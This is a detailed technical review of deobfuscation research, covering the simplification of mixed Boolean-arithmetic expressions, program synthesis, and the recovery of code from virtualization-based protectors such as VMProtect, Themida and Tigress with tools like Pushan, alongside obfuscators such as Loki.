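Bitwise operations treat every bit position separately. Let *s*(*a*, *b*) be the result of applying the expression to single bits *a* and *b*, so that in the example *s*(1, 0) = 2·1 − 1 = 1. If *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the bits of `x`, starting from the last, and likewise for `y`, the value of the whole expression is

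*e*(*x*, *y*) = *s*(*x*₀, *y*₀) + 2·*s*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + 4·*s*(*x*₂, *y*₂) + …

For 12 and 5, or 1100 and 0101 in binary, this gives 1 + 2·0 + 4·2 + 8·1 = 17. The sum uses only the four numbers *s*(0, 0), *s*(1, 0), *s*(0, 1) and *s*(1, 1), however long the words are. Two linear expressions that agree on these four therefore agree on all words, so four checks are enough to show that they agree on all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit inputs.

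The four numbers also lead directly to a simpler expression. Any linear expression in two variables can be written as *c* + *p*·x + *q*·y + *r*·(x AND y), with four constants to find. Each row of the truth table determines one of them:

| x | y | 2 × (x OR y) − (x XOR y) | General form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2·0 − 0 = 0 | *c* | *c* = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2·1 − 1 = 1 | *c* + *p* | *p* = 1 |
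| 0 | 1 | 2·1 − 1 = 1 | *c* + *q* | *q* = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2·1 − 0 = 2 | *c* + *p* + *q* + *r* | *r* = 0 |

The expression is therefore x + y.

*Efficient Deobfuscation of Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler, 2022) proves that an analyst need only insert the full machine words 0 and 1 into the whole expression, without splitting it into terms. The higher bits of these words are all 0, so they add the same amount in every row, and the analyst can read that amount from the first row.

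This makes the disguised subtraction `(x ^ y) + 2*(x | ~y) + 2` just as easy to simplify. When both inputs are 0, `~y` is a word of all ones, which equals −1 in wrap-around arithmetic, so the formula gives 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. The other three rows give 1, −1 and 0. The coefficients are 1 for x, −1 for y and 0 for x AND y, so the expression is x − y.

The proof requires the expression to be linear. The product `x*y` equals `x & y` when both inputs are 0 or 1, but for 2 and 3 the product is 6 and the bitwise AND is 2. Multiplication mixes bit positions, so the four rows do not determine it. They also do not determine an expression with a bit mask such as `x & 255`, which equals `x` for 0 and 1 but is 0 for 256. A tool that applied the four-row method without checking that the expression is linear could return a wrong answer.

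Zhou, Main and two colleagues published the underlying theorem in 2007 as a way to generate disguised expressions. According to Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler, nobody used it for deobfuscation for years, possibly because the original statement contained an error. Liu and colleagues then used the connection between single bits and whole words to simplify expressions, and report success on all of the roughly 10,000 expressions in their test set.

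Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler's tool, SiMBA, solved all 10,000 linear expressions in another group's test set, averaging 0.24 milliseconds with two variables and 1.5 with five. An older tool, MBA-Solver, turned disguised versions of `x + y` into a correct but longer sum of three terms, because it built its answers from less convenient expressions than x, y and x AND y. SiMBA also works when the obfuscator has multiplied the result by one constant and added another, since the expression remains linear. The number of rows doubles with each extra variable, but five variables still need only 32.

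Newer tools also simplify nonlinear expressions. Trail of Bits' *Simplifying MBA obfuscation with CoBRA* (2026) describes a program that identifies an expression's type and applies a suitable method. For example, it splits expressions with masks into groups of bits and temporarily replaces repeated parts of an expression with new variables. In the developers' own test, it simplified 72,960 of 73,066 expressions from seven collections. The other 106 mixed bitwise operations and arithmetic in ways that let carries between bits affect the result.

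### Guessing the calculation from samples

Program synthesis avoids reading the disguised code at all. The analyst runs a piece of code on various inputs, records the outputs, and has a tool search for a short expression that produces the same ones. From the disguised addition, the samples might be:

| x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 17 |
| 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

The expression `x + y` fits all three, and it would be just as easy to find if the obfuscated formula filled a page. Blazytko, Contag and colleagues point out in *Syntia* (2017) that the difficulty depends on how complex the calculation is, not on how the obfuscator has written it. A long calculation with no short equivalent remains hard to guess.

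The tool described in *Syntia* divides a recorded run into short pieces and uses Monte Carlo tree search to find an expression for each. The search builds an expression through a series of choices, such as making it a sum and then making the left side `x`. It completes unfinished expressions at random, compares their outputs with those sampled from the original code, and spends more time on the choices that have led to closer matches. *Syntia* reports that the tool found 489 of 500 randomly generated expressions disguised with mixed Boolean-arithmetic, and succeeded on more than 94% of the arithmetic handlers tested in commercial protectors.

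*Greybox Program Synthesis* (2021) uses symbolic execution to produce the full formula, then uses samples to find shorter replacements for parts of it. The tool looks up these replacements in a collection of expressions computed in advance, rather than searching from scratch each time. If part of a formula gives 17, 12 and 7 on the three samples above, the tool can look up those outputs and find `x + y`. This helps when the whole formula is too complex to guess at once.

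Although one mismatched sample proves a guess wrong, a guess that matches many samples can still be wrong. Suppose a piece of code returns `x + y` except when `x` is one particular 32-bit number, such as a secret number that unlocks a function. A thousand random values of `x` have only about a one in four million chance of including that number. The tool would almost certainly report plain addition and miss the exception, which is what the analyst most needs to know about. *AI-based Blackbox Code Deobfuscation* (2021) describes such methods as rarely sound or complete, meaning that their answers can be wrong and they can fail to find an answer that exists.

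To prove a guess, the analyst can use a solver to search for an input on which the original and the guess differ. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the two are equal on every input. But this requires a formula for the original code, so the analyst has to return to the complicated expression that synthesis avoided, and the query may time out. CoBRA can either prove a result with Z3 or test it on random inputs. Only the proof rules out a rare input on which the two expressions differ, though Trail of Bits describes every result as confirmed correct.

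Four chosen inputs are enough to prove a simplification of a linear MBA expression correct, because the analyst already knows the expression's form. But *Syntia* samples code whose form is unknown, so an exception remains possible however many samples it takes.

### Combined transformations

Obfuscators often apply several transformations at once, so the analyst has to alternate between methods. Suppose that block 4 of the flattened function sets its successor with

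```
next = 2*(x | y) - (x ^ y) - x - y + 2;
```

The next block now appears to depend on `x` and `y`. An MBA simplifier reduces the first two terms to `x + y`, which cancels against `- x - y` and leaves 2. The unflattening tool can connect block 4 to block 2 only after this simplification. Reconnecting blocks may show that a variable in an opaque predicate is constant, so constant propagation can remove another branch.

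Sudhir and colleagues therefore repeat their simplifications until nothing changes. Their tool sends the solver only the expression that decides a jump, without the conditions accumulated along the path. This keeps the queries small and is enough to remove the evenness test. It may leave some impossible branches in the graph, such as those created by ACProtect's paired jumps, but they aim to recover every possible jump, even if that means including a few extra ones. For any scrambled arithmetic that remains, they recommend a specialised tool such as MBA-Blast.

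Some researchers instead give the decompiled code to a language model and ask for a cleaner version. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* compared nine models on programs with up to six levels of obfuscation. At the highest level, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.89% for preserving the program's meaning, and ChatDEOB, a model trained specifically for deobfuscation, scored 58.30%. Newer models may well do better. The score combines a learned measure of similarity with features extracted from the code, so a high score does not prove that the cleaned program behaves like the original.

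## How is code recovered from a virtualization-based protector?

Once a protector has virtualized a function, a disassembler shows only the interpreter. The example function `f`, which adds `y` to `x` if `x` is greater than 10 and subtracts it otherwise, became fourteen bytes of bytecode:

```
3A 07 0A C4 5E 0A 3A 91 22 6D 3A 91 B8 6D
```

Recovering the function from such a program is called devirtualization. An analyst can either learn what each byte means and then read the bytecode, or ignore the bytes and watch what the interpreter does with `x` and `y`.

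### Reading the interpreter first

Rolles described a way to read the bytecode in a 2009 workshop paper on virtualization obfuscators. The analyst finds the interpreter, works out what each handler does, writes a disassembler for the bytecode, and then translates and simplifies the result. *Deobfuscation of Virtualization-Obfuscated Software* (Coogan, Lu and Debray, 2011) calls this approach "outside-in" because the analyst has to understand the interpreter before the program inside it.

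The example's interpreter is easy to find because it has a central loop, but commercial protectors remove that loop or add a fake one. In *VMHunt*, Xu, Ming and colleagues (2018) found that the protector Code Virtualizer adds a fake dispatch loop with a steadily increasing number that looks like a virtual program counter. Two public tools that search for dispatch loops analyzed the fake loop and missed the real interpreter.

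Xu and colleagues instead look for the point where the interpreter starts. Most protected programs virtualize only a few sensitive functions, because virtualized code is slow and protectors can't translate some kinds of code correctly. The program saves all the processor's registers to memory before the interpreter starts and restores them when it finishes. The virtualized code lies between these two points. Ordinary functions occasionally save every register too, so the team's tool also checks whether the code in between is very long and mostly removable. In a recorded run of the search program grep, the tool found seven candidates and correctly kept the two that were virtualized.

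The analyst next works out what each handler does. The handler for `22` removes two values from the stack and puts back their sum, so `22` means addition. In a commercial protector, the same handler may contain opaque predicates and scrambled arithmetic, which the analyst has to simplify first. Salwan, Bardin and Potet note in *Symbolic deobfuscation* (2018) that the analyst must also learn where each instruction keeps its operands. In the example, `07` uses the byte after it, so the `0A` in third place is the number 10. A disassembler that treated `0A` as an instruction would misread the bytes that follow.

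With this information, the analyst can write a short program that prints the bytecode as named instructions. To translate them, the analyst executes them symbolically:

| Position | Instruction | Stack afterwards | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | push x | x | |
| 1 | push 10 | x, 10 | |
| 3 | compare | x > 10 | |
| 4 | jump to 10 if the top value is 0 | empty | `if (!(x > 10)) goto L10;` |
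| 6–8 | push x, push y, add | x + y | |
| 9 | return | | `return x + y;` |
| 10–12 | push x, push y, subtract | x − y | `L10:` |
| 13 | return | | `return x - y;` |

The last column is the original function, without the stack. Salwan and colleagues describe this procedure as slow and heavily dependent on the analyst's skill. The analyst also has to repeat at least part of it for each protected program with a new instruction set.

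### Recording a run

The other approach starts with an execution trace, a recording of every instruction the processor runs and the values it uses. For `f(12, 3)`, the recording mixes the interpreter's own work with the calculation the programmer wrote:

| Position | Work of the interpreter | Work on the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fetch `3A`, find its handler | push 12 |
| 1 | fetch `07`, find its handler, push 10 | none |
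| 3 | fetch `C4`, find its handler | 12 > 10, so push 1 |
| 4 | fetch `5E`, find its handler, read the jump target | 1 is not 0, so do not jump |
| 6 | fetch `3A`, find its handler | push 12 |
| 7 | fetch `91`, find its handler | push 3 |
| 8 | fetch `22`, find its handler | 12 + 3 = 15 |
| 9 | fetch `6D`, find its handler | return 15 |

The middle column would be the same for any `x` above 10 and any `y`. An analyst who can separate the two columns can discard the interpreter without learning how it works.

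Real recordings are too long to sort by hand. Coogan and colleagues counted the instructions that small programs ran before and after protection, leaving out library and start-up code:

| Program | Original | With VMProtect | With Code Virtualizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial | 92 | 15,365 | 172,249 |
| Fibonacci | 151 | 16,438 | 223,053 |
| MD5 checksum | 2,257 | 77,219 | 5,732,714 |

Taint analysis finds the right-hand column by following the input forward. The tool marks `x` and `y` as tainted when the function starts, then marks every value the program computes from a tainted value. The sum 15 is tainted because it comes from 12 and 3, but the byte `22` is not, because the interpreter reads it from a fixed table.

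Salwan and colleagues then replace everything untainted with its recorded value. In one example, a function computes `(1 + 2) * (x + (6 ^ 3))` in many small steps. Only `x` is tainted, so the tool replaces 1 + 2 with 3 and 6 XOR 3 with 5, which leaves `3 * (x + 5)`. The same replacement removes the interpreter's fetching and dispatching, because their results do not come from the input.

### Working backwards from the result

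Slicing instead works backwards from a result the analyst chooses, such as the returned 15. The tool finds the instructions that contributed to that result, and the analyst can discard the rest.

Coogan and colleagues explain that ordinary slicing fails on virtualized code because it also keeps any instruction that determines whether another one runs. The slice therefore contains most of the interpreter. For example, the addition handler runs only because the dispatcher selected it, so the slice includes the dispatcher and the code that fetched and decoded the byte `22`.

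Coogan and colleagues avoid this by tracing only values. When an instruction reads a number from memory, their tool looks for the instruction that last wrote that number and ignores how the program calculated the address. In the example, the tool traces 15 back to the addition, then to the 12 and 3 on the stack, and finally to `x` and `y`, without reaching the bytecode.

This also removes the test `x > 10`, because the value 15 is not computed from it. The tool therefore searches separately for jumps whose destination depends on the result of a comparison. VMProtect can hide the comparison by storing two possible bytecode positions side by side in memory and using the result to calculate which one to read. The position that the program reads is a plain number with no trace of the comparison, so the tool also has to examine how the program calculated the address it read from.

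Coogan and colleagues start from the program's calls to the operating system, which malware has to make to open files, send data or do anything else outside its own memory. A protector can still interfere by creating false connections between the program and the interpreter. Code Virtualizer, for instance, appears to replace a constant such as 1 with a variable that it repeatedly increments and decrements, so all of those changes seem to contribute to the result.

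### Following single bits and avoiding oversimplification

In *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code*, Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2015) combine the two directions, following input forwards and output backwards. They found that tainting whole bytes was too imprecise. If an obfuscator packs one bit of input into a byte with seven bits of its own, the whole byte appears to depend on the input, and so does everything computed from it.

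Their tool taints individual bits and records which input each came from. The source matters for expressions such as `x ^ x`, which is 0 for every `x`. Without it, the tool would mark the result as tainted because both operands are. Obfuscators use such expressions to build constants and opaque predicates. On a binary search routine protected with EXECryptor, byte-level tainting barely simplified the control-flow graph, while the more precise method recovered one close to the original.

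A simplifier can also remove too much from a recording. Yadegari and colleagues give the example of a program that reads a number `n` and multiplies 1 by 2, 3 and so on up to `n`. In a recording with `n = 3`, every multiplication has known values, so a simplifier can reduce the whole program to one instruction that prints 6. This is correct for that run but loses the factorial computation. The input determines how often the loop repeats, although no value in the multiplications comes from it directly. Their tool therefore does not carry constants past a test that depends on the input.

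### Comparing four trace-based methods

Xu and colleagues extend slicing to programs that are only partly virtualized. After finding where the interpreter starts and stops, they keep the instructions that affect the memory or restored registers that the rest of the program can read. They then use symbolic execution to turn these instructions into a formula.

They applied this to "tears", a ransomware program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Its virtualized part generates the encryption key from the program's start time. The 128-bit key consists of the results of four simple calculations on that time, one of which adds 1. The protector had replaced this addition with ten additions and subtractions of constants such as 522,959,846. Anyone who knows the start time can recalculate the key.

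Salwan and colleagues go further and produce a new program. They combine formulas from several runs into a tree of conditions and pass it to the compiler system LLVM, which simplifies the tree and generates machine code.

| Study | What the method keeps | Test programs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coogan and colleagues | Values that reach system calls, and related tests | 6 programs, each protected with VMProtect and Code Virtualizer | Kept 38–75% of the original instructions under VMProtect and 61–93% under Code Virtualizer; removed 95–100% and 54–92% of the added ones |
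| Yadegari and colleagues | Instructions that connect input to output | 11 programs or parts of programs, with up to four protectors | Average graph similarity of 81–87%, depending on the protector |
| Xu and colleagues | Instructions that affect the code outside the interpreter | 6 open-source programs and 10 malware samples | Kept less than 0.2% of each recording; a solver confirmed the formulas for the open-source programs |
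| Salwan and colleagues | Input-dependent calculations from several runs | 20 hash functions with 46 protection settings each, 920 programs in all | Recovered working code for hash-like functions and solved the Tigress Challenge, apart from code generated at run time |

These results are hard to compare because each group used its own measure. Coogan and colleagues compared only instruction names, such as `add`, not what the instructions operated on. The solver check by Xu and colleagues is much stricter, but it applies only to the path the program took during the recording.

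The graph similarity that Yadegari and colleagues reported may be too high. Sudhir and colleagues found that the algorithm used to calculate it often judged identical graphs to be different. It was exact for only 36 of 491 test pairs, while their replacement was exact for 389. When they applied the replacement to the graphs that Yadegari and colleagues had released, the highest similarity was 53%. Sudhir and colleagues were judging a competing method and had only the graphs, not the recovered code, but they tested their measure on graphs with known differences.

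### What a recording leaves out

The recording of `f(12, 3)` contains no subtraction. The program never ran the handler for `B8`, and no analysis of this recording can reveal what that handler does. The best possible result is:

```
if (x > 10) return x + y;
else        /* unknown */
```

Here the recorded test at least shows that the recording is incomplete. The analyst can use a solver to find an input that fails the test, such as `x = 0`, and make a second recording, which shows the subtraction. Salwan and colleagues repeat this for every test that depends on the input. Yadegari and colleagues also use it to find more paths, and they found that solvers often ran out of time or memory on conditions from the original recording but could solve the same conditions after simplification.

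The method works best for programs with few paths. Salwan and colleagues tested it on hash functions with one or two paths each. They consider their tool complete only for programs with perhaps fewer than 100 paths, and only if the input doesn't determine which memory addresses the program uses. A program with twenty independent two-way branches in a row has over a million paths.

A single test can keep a solver from finding the input that reaches a branch. Sudhir and colleagues wrote a program that calculates a hash, a scrambled number, from its input and prints "Correct!" only if the hash is 226292709949525. The input 4294967295 produces this value, but a solver has to reverse the hash to find it. The solver Z3 found no answer in three hours, even without any obfuscation. An analyst who relies on recordings of the program running would never see the successful branch, although its code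 is in the file.

### Pushan's map of the bytecode

Sudhir and colleagues designed their tool, Pushan, to recover such branches without an input that reaches them. It emulates the protected code on symbolic values instead of relying on a recording, and builds the control-flow graph as it goes.

In an ordinary graph of the interpreter, each handler is a single block. The handler for `push x` runs at bytecode positions 0, 6 and 10 of `f`, so its block has arrows to whatever follows each of those positions, and the graph doesn't show which arrow belongs to which position.

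Pushan labels each block with two numbers, the address of the machine code and the value of the virtual program counter. The three uses of `push x` become three separate nodes. Kinder had proposed this idea in 2012 but tested it on only one toy program. For `f`, leaving out the dispatcher's own blocks, the graph is:

```
(push x, 0) -> (push number, 1) -> (compare, 3) -> (jump if 0, 4)

(jump if 0, 4) -> (push x, 6)  -> (push y, 7)  -> (add, 8)       -> (return, 9)
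(jump if 0, 4) -> (push x, 10) -> (push y, 11) -> (subtract, 12) -> (return, 13)
```

Both branches are there, including the subtraction that the recording missed. The jump at position 4 depends on `x`, which has no fixed value, so Pushan follows both branches without looking for a value of `x` that would lead to either one.

Protectors often calculate the address of the next handler with a long formula instead of writing it into the jump. Pushan uses a solver to find which addresses the formula can produce, leaving out the path constraints. In the hash program, the last jump has two possible destinations, and Pushan finds both without reversing the hash. An opaque predicate has only one possible destination, so Pushan deletes the other branch.

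Pushan emulates each node at most once per round to keep the work manageable. If a second path reaches a node already in the graph, Pushan adds an arrow to it and stops following that path. Twenty tests in a row therefore add a few dozen nodes instead of a million separate paths.

### Why Pushan has to forget some values

Visiting each node only once causes a problem with loops. Suppose a protected function contains this loop:

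```
i = 0;
do { work(); i = i + 1; } while (i < 10);
```

On the first visit, `i` goes from 0 to 1. The test 1 < 10 is true, and because the value of `i` is known, the test looks like an opaque predicate. Pushan removes the loop's exit and all the code after it.

The jump back to the start of the loop reveals the mistake, because it arrives with `i = 1` but the first visit began with `i = 0`. When two paths meet with different values in the same place, Pushan replaces the value with an unknown, a step called symbolization. In the next round `i` could be anything, so the test could pass or fail, and the exit reappears. Pushan repeats this until it finds no more values to replace.

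This does not happen to the virtual program counter, because it is part of each node's label. Paths with different counters reach different nodes, so their values never merge. If the counter became unknown, Pushan could not determine which bytecode instruction came next.

Pushan then simplifies the graph. Because the bytecode never changes, constant propagation determines which handler each byte selects, and dead-code elimination then removes the fetch and dispatch code. The tool also removes values that the program writes to the stack and immediately reads back. In the example, these steps turn the chain of pushes, additions and returns into `return x + y` and `return x - y`.

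Some simplifications target one product. For example, Themida splits each conditional jump into two. The first stores the result of the test in a variable and the second reads it. Pushan joins them again. Finally, a modified decompiler prints the result as C-like code. Standard decompilers use one processor register to track the top of the stack, and this fails when a protector disguises a simple subtraction from that register as `not(not(rsp) + 0x18)`. Sudhir and colleagues added rules for such cases.

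### How well Pushan works

Sudhir and colleagues tested Pushan on 1,000 random hash functions that they generated and protected with three configurations of Tigress. Pushan successfully processed 988 of them and recovered exact graphs for 982. The earlier tool by Salwan and colleagues finished only 647 within three days. On those 647, Pushan recovered 643 exact graphs and the earlier tool recovered 68. The published comparison instead sets the 988 programs Pushan processed against the earlier tool's 68 complete graphs, which are different measures.

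A correct graph could still contain wrong calculations, so Sudhir and colleagues also ran the recovered code on 100 inputs per program. For 956 programs, every output matched the original program's. They tested the intermediate code that Pushan passes to its decompiler, not the final C-like text.

To test Pushan on commercial protectors, Sudhir and colleagues took fourteen functions from malware, open-source software and their own test programs, and protected each one once with VMProtect and once with Themida. Pushan recovered the exact graph in 17 of the 28 cases. Most of the others were close, but a function from the image library libpng scored 69% under VMProtect and 47% under Themida. The researchers attribute this to Pushan removing blocks that had no real effect.

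These tests also show how much virtualization can enlarge a program. Sudhir and colleagues report that six malware samples grew from 1,125 instructions to 531,790 under VMProtect and to more than five million under Themida. But their counts for the individual samples add up to only 772 original instructions, so the growth under VMProtect was between 470-fold and 690-fold. Small functions grow proportionally more. One grew from 15 instructions to 37,951 under VMProtect, which suggests that much of the increase comes from the interpreter rather than the translated function.

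Sudhir and colleagues analysed malware from VirusTotal with Pushan, which took 85 minutes to reduce a virtualized function to 476 lines. With help from a language model, they identified the function as a random-number generator used to decrypt a script. The script modified a commercial disk utility, apparently to avoid its licence check. They concluded that the program was a tool for software piracy and that the hidden function did nothing else harmful.

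### Pushan's limits

Sudhir and colleagues tested VMProtect 3.5.0 and Themida 3.1.1.0. For compliance reasons, they could not buy newer versions of VMProtect, so their results may not apply to current versions. They also switched off every protection except virtualization. Protected programs encountered in practice may also be packed, check for debuggers or use several other transformations, and the analyst would have to deal with those separately.

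Pushan needs to find the virtual program counter because half of every node's label comes from it. In VMProtect, the counter can move from one register to another, so Pushan looks for a register that points into random-looking data and steps through it, as a counter would when reading encrypted bytecode. For Themida and Tigress, it looks for the first time the program reads from an unusual part of the file. These rules worked for every VMProtect, Themida and Tigress program in the test. For five puzzles from security competitions, each with its own virtual machine, Sudhir and colleagues had to specify the counter's location by hand. They could have to do the same for a protector that hid its counter in a new way.

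An obfuscator could also exploit symbolization by adding false paths that bring different values to the same place, which could make Pushan treat a constant as unknown. The recovered graph might then contain false branches or lack real ones. Pushan is also slow, because every loop with a fixed number of repetitions can require another round. One function with 851,284 protected instructions took about ten hours.

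### Studying the protector with known code

An analyst who can obtain a copy of the protector can start by protecting code of their own choice and studying the output, instead of starting with the unknown program. Li and colleagues described this method as a chosen-instruction attack in a 2022 paper on commercial protectors. The name resembles that of the chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which the attacker can have any message encrypted and examine the result.

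Suppose an analyst protects two functions that are identical except that one returns `x + y` and the other returns `x - y`. If the protector uses the same interpreter for both, the differences between the protected versions point to the handlers for addition and subtraction. The analyst already knows what each function computes, and can repeat the experiment with any other instruction.

The instruction set changes from one protected program to the next, so the analyst looks for what stays the same across many protected copies, such as how the handlers pass values to one another. The analyst also needs the right protector, preferably in the right version. Xu and colleagues mention FinSpy, malware with custom virtualization that nobody can buy and experiment with.

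VMPredator, a tool that Kim and colleagues presented in May 2026, relies on the fact that each VMProtect handler has to store its result on the virtual machine's stack or in its virtual registers. The tool finds these stores in a recording and searches back from each one to the previous calculated jump, which marks the start of the handler. This means it doesn't need a central dispatch loop. It then uses symbolic execution to produce a formula for each handler and combines the formulas.

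For a program that only computes `r = x + y`, VMPredator found 83 handler runs and correctly reduced them to one addition. It gave exactly correct results for 1,048 of 1,051 test programs with twenty instructions each. In the other three, it replaced parts of very deep formulas with constants. Kim and colleagues leave recovering branches to future work, so VMPredator can recover the calculation in a recording of `f(12, 3)` but not the missing subtraction.

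## Which protected code still resists analysis, and why?

Pushan, the devirtualization tool built by Sudhir and colleagues, deobfuscated 988 of 1,000 programs protected with Tigress. A solver failed on one of the team's small examples that had no protection, so obfuscation is only one reason analysis fails. Protected code can resist analysis because its obfuscator exploits weaknesses in particular tools, or because the code performs a calculation that is hard to reverse in any form. Cryptographers have also proved general limits on obfuscation, but these apply to a much stricter kind than commercial products provide.

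### Defences aimed at particular tools

Symbolic execution follows both branches of every test that depends on the input, so an obfuscator can overwhelm it by adding tests. This function copies `x` one bit at a time:

```
unsigned copy(unsigned x) {
    unsigned r = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 32; i++)
        if ((x >> i) & 1) r = r | (1u << i);
    return r;
}
```

Each bit of `x` decides one test, so the function has 2³² paths, about 4.3 billion, and all of them return `x`. The processor runs the function almost instantly, but a tool that explores the paths one by one can't finish in a practical amount of time, a problem analysts call path explosion.

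The same function causes little trouble for other methods. With program synthesis, an analyst needs only a few samples to guess that the output equals the input. Pushan emulates each node of its graph at most once per round, however many paths lead to it. *Loki* criticises earlier defences because an analyst who meets a defence against one method can switch to another.

Zou and colleagues address a different weakness, the tables in many C++ programs that describe how to clean up memory after an error. VMProtect and Code Virtualizer leave these tables readable because the operating system needs them. The tables also show where functions begin and which code handles which errors, so decompilers such as IDA Pro use them to rebuild part of a program's structure. The group's obfuscator, XuanJia, gives the operating system a substitute table and keeps the real one encrypted inside the virtual machine.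 This hides the table's information from analysts but does not make the bytecode harder to interpret.

### How Loki combines its defences

Loki is an academic obfuscator designed to block all known automated attacks at once. Its designers had found that dead-code elimination alone removed at least half the instructions from the handlers of VMProtect and Themida, but it removed only about 1% from Loki's.

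In most virtual machines, one handler adds and another subtracts. Loki merges three to five operations into a single handler that performs all of them every time. With only two, the result would be

e₀(*k*)·(x + y) + e₁(*k*)·(x − y)

The key *k* selects the operation. For one key, e₀ is 1 and e₁ is 0, so the handler returns the sum, and for another key it returns the difference. Taint analysis and slicing keep both calculations because they both feed into the result. An analyst who runs the program can observe *k* and cancel the unwanted term, but one who only reads the file has to find a valid key first. Some of Loki's keys are factors of a large number, and the solver Z3, given an hour for each, found none of 1,000 such keys. Loki's designers still consider the keys their weakest component, partly because a specialised factoring program might find them.

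Loki then disguises everything with mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA) expressions. It replaces part of a formula with an equivalent expression from a collection of 843,467, and repeats this on the result 20 to 30 times. The sum `x + y` might become `(x ^ y) + 2*(x & y)`, after which `x ^ y` might become `(x | y) - (x & y)`. Some replacements make the expression nonlinear by putting arithmetic inside a bitwise operation, so the usual method for linear expressions does not directly apply. MBA-Blast simplified only 0.5% of Loki's expressions.

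Program synthesis ignores how the code is written, so Loki also makes the calculations themselves longer. It combines consecutive steps of the original program into one expression, such as `(x + y) * (x ^ y)`. With three variables and six kinds of operation, there are 54 possible expressions with one operation, 17,496 with three and 314,928 with four, ignoring bracket placement.

Loki's designers compared it with Tigress:

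| Attack | Measure | Loki | Tigress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint analysis | Instructions removed | about 18% | 45% |
| Slicing | Instructions removed | 5–8% | 22% |
| Symbolic execution, with Loki's key known | Handlers simplified | 18% | 31% |
| Program synthesis | Success rate | 19% | 67% |

Without the key, symbolic execution simplified none of Loki's handlers. Loki's designers ran these tests themselves, with a limit of one hour per attempt, and used the synthesis tool from *Syntia*, which dates from 2017. The prototype cannot handle branches and has to unroll loops, so the tests do not show how well the design would protect a program with complicated control flow.

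Programs protected with Loki ran 301 to 482 times slower than the originals. VMProtect's strongest setting slowed the same programs by a factor of 5,806 to 15,411. In the media player VLC, protecting the function that decrypts DVD keys with Loki increased the function's running time from about 3 microseconds to 0.94 milliseconds. A viewer would not notice this delay if it happened once at start-up, but the same slowdown in code that runs for every frame could make the player unusable.

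### Newer attacks on scrambled arithmetic

Loki's designers calculate that an attacker who retraces the obfuscator's steps might have to try 6.1 × 10¹⁷⁷ combinations of replacements to undo one of its expressions. Some simplifiers don't need to retrace those steps. Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler (2023) point out in *Simplification of General Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* that their earlier tool SiMBA uses only an expression's values. It therefore gives the right answer whenever the expression is equivalent to a linear one, however it is written.

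This matters for Loki because its symbolic-execution test hid seven simple operations, and five of them (addition, subtraction, AND, OR and XOR) are linear. An analyst who knew the key should be able to identify any of these five by evaluating the handler with each input set to 0 or 1, however many replacements Loki had made. Multiplication and shifting would remain hidden, as would most of the longer combined operations. Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler did not test Loki's expressions, so this attack has not been demonstrated.

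Their newer tool, GAMBA, can also simplify many expressions that are not equivalent to linear ones. It temporarily replaces awkward parts with new variables. In

```
((-x) ^ y) - 2*(~(-x) & y)
```

the arithmetic inside the bitwise operations prevents a direct solution. If X stands for `-x`, the expression becomes `(X ^ y) - 2*(~X & y)`, which is linear. Its values for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, −1 and 0, so it equals X − y, and the original equals −x − y.

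GAMBA simplified 492 of 500 long expressions generated with Tigress. It had the most difficulty with expressions that had many variables or constants inside bitwise operations. Reichenwallner and Meerwald-Stadler conclude that every MBA expression is solvable in general, but they cannot expect GAMBA to simplify every input. Finding the shortest equivalent of an arbitrary MBA expression is NP-hard, but the expressions an obfuscator generates aren't necessarily hard to simplify.

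*Scrambler* (2026) describes a tool that produces more complex expressions than Loki and other obfuscators do, by measures such as length and how often arithmetic and bitwise operations alternate. These measures concern potency, the difficulty for a human reader, and are weak evidence of resilience to automatic tools. For example, GAMBA solved all 1,000 linear expressions in one collection, although they contained an average of 268 operators and operands.

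Synthesis tools have also improved since Loki's tests. *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic* (Bathie, Mouillon and Fijalkow, 2026) uses graphics processors to try all expressions in order of size, counting every operator and variable. Many parallel threads each build a different expression, compare it with 16 samples and discard it if it does not match. Within 60 seconds, the program solved nearly all test problems up to size 11 and some up to size 16.

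Loki's designers measure size in the same way, and their examples of combined operations have sizes 7 and 9. Operations of these sizes may no longer be long enough to resist analysis, although Bathie and colleagues tested random expressions instead of Loki's and did not include shifts. An obfuscator could respond with longer operations, because the search soon becomes too large. With five variables, there are 439 million candidates of size 10, and none of the programs Bathie and colleagues tested solved a problem above size 16 in the time allowed.

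### Recovering a program and inverting it

To recover a program is to find out what calculation it performs. To invert it is to find an input that produces a chosen output. An analyst can succeed at the first and fail at the second, as with the hash program that Sudhir and colleagues gave to Z3. Its main part is:

```
while (input_num != 0) {
    hash = ((hash << 5) + hash) + (input_num % 10);
    hash = hash ^ (hash >> 3);
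    input_num /= 10;
}
if (hash == 226292709949525) puts("Correct!");
else                         puts("Wrong!");
```

Each round multiplies the hash by 33, adds the last decimal digit of the input, and combines the result with a shifted copy of itself. Z3 ran for three hours without finding the input that leads to "Correct!", even though this code needs no deobfuscation. Pushan can recover both branches without that input.

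Z3's failure does not prove that the calculation is hard to invert. A person who has the code can work backwards. The XOR step leaves the top three bits unchanged, and each lower bit follows from the one three places above it, so the step is easy to undo. What remains is 33 times the previous hash plus a digit, so dividing by 33 gives the digit as the remainder:

| Hash after the round | XOR undone | Remainder (digit) | Previous hash |
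|---|---|---|---|
| 226292709949525 | 236578448080990 | 4 | 7169043881242 |
| 7169043881242 | 6926628195467 | 2 | 209897824105 |
| 209897824105 | 232419746568 | 9 | 7043022623 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 187 | 174 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

After ten rounds, the digits form the missing input, 4294967295. This works because the hash starts at 0 and the input is too short to make it overflow. Recovering the code made the inversion possible here, since an analyst wouldn't think to divide by 33 without seeing the multiplication.

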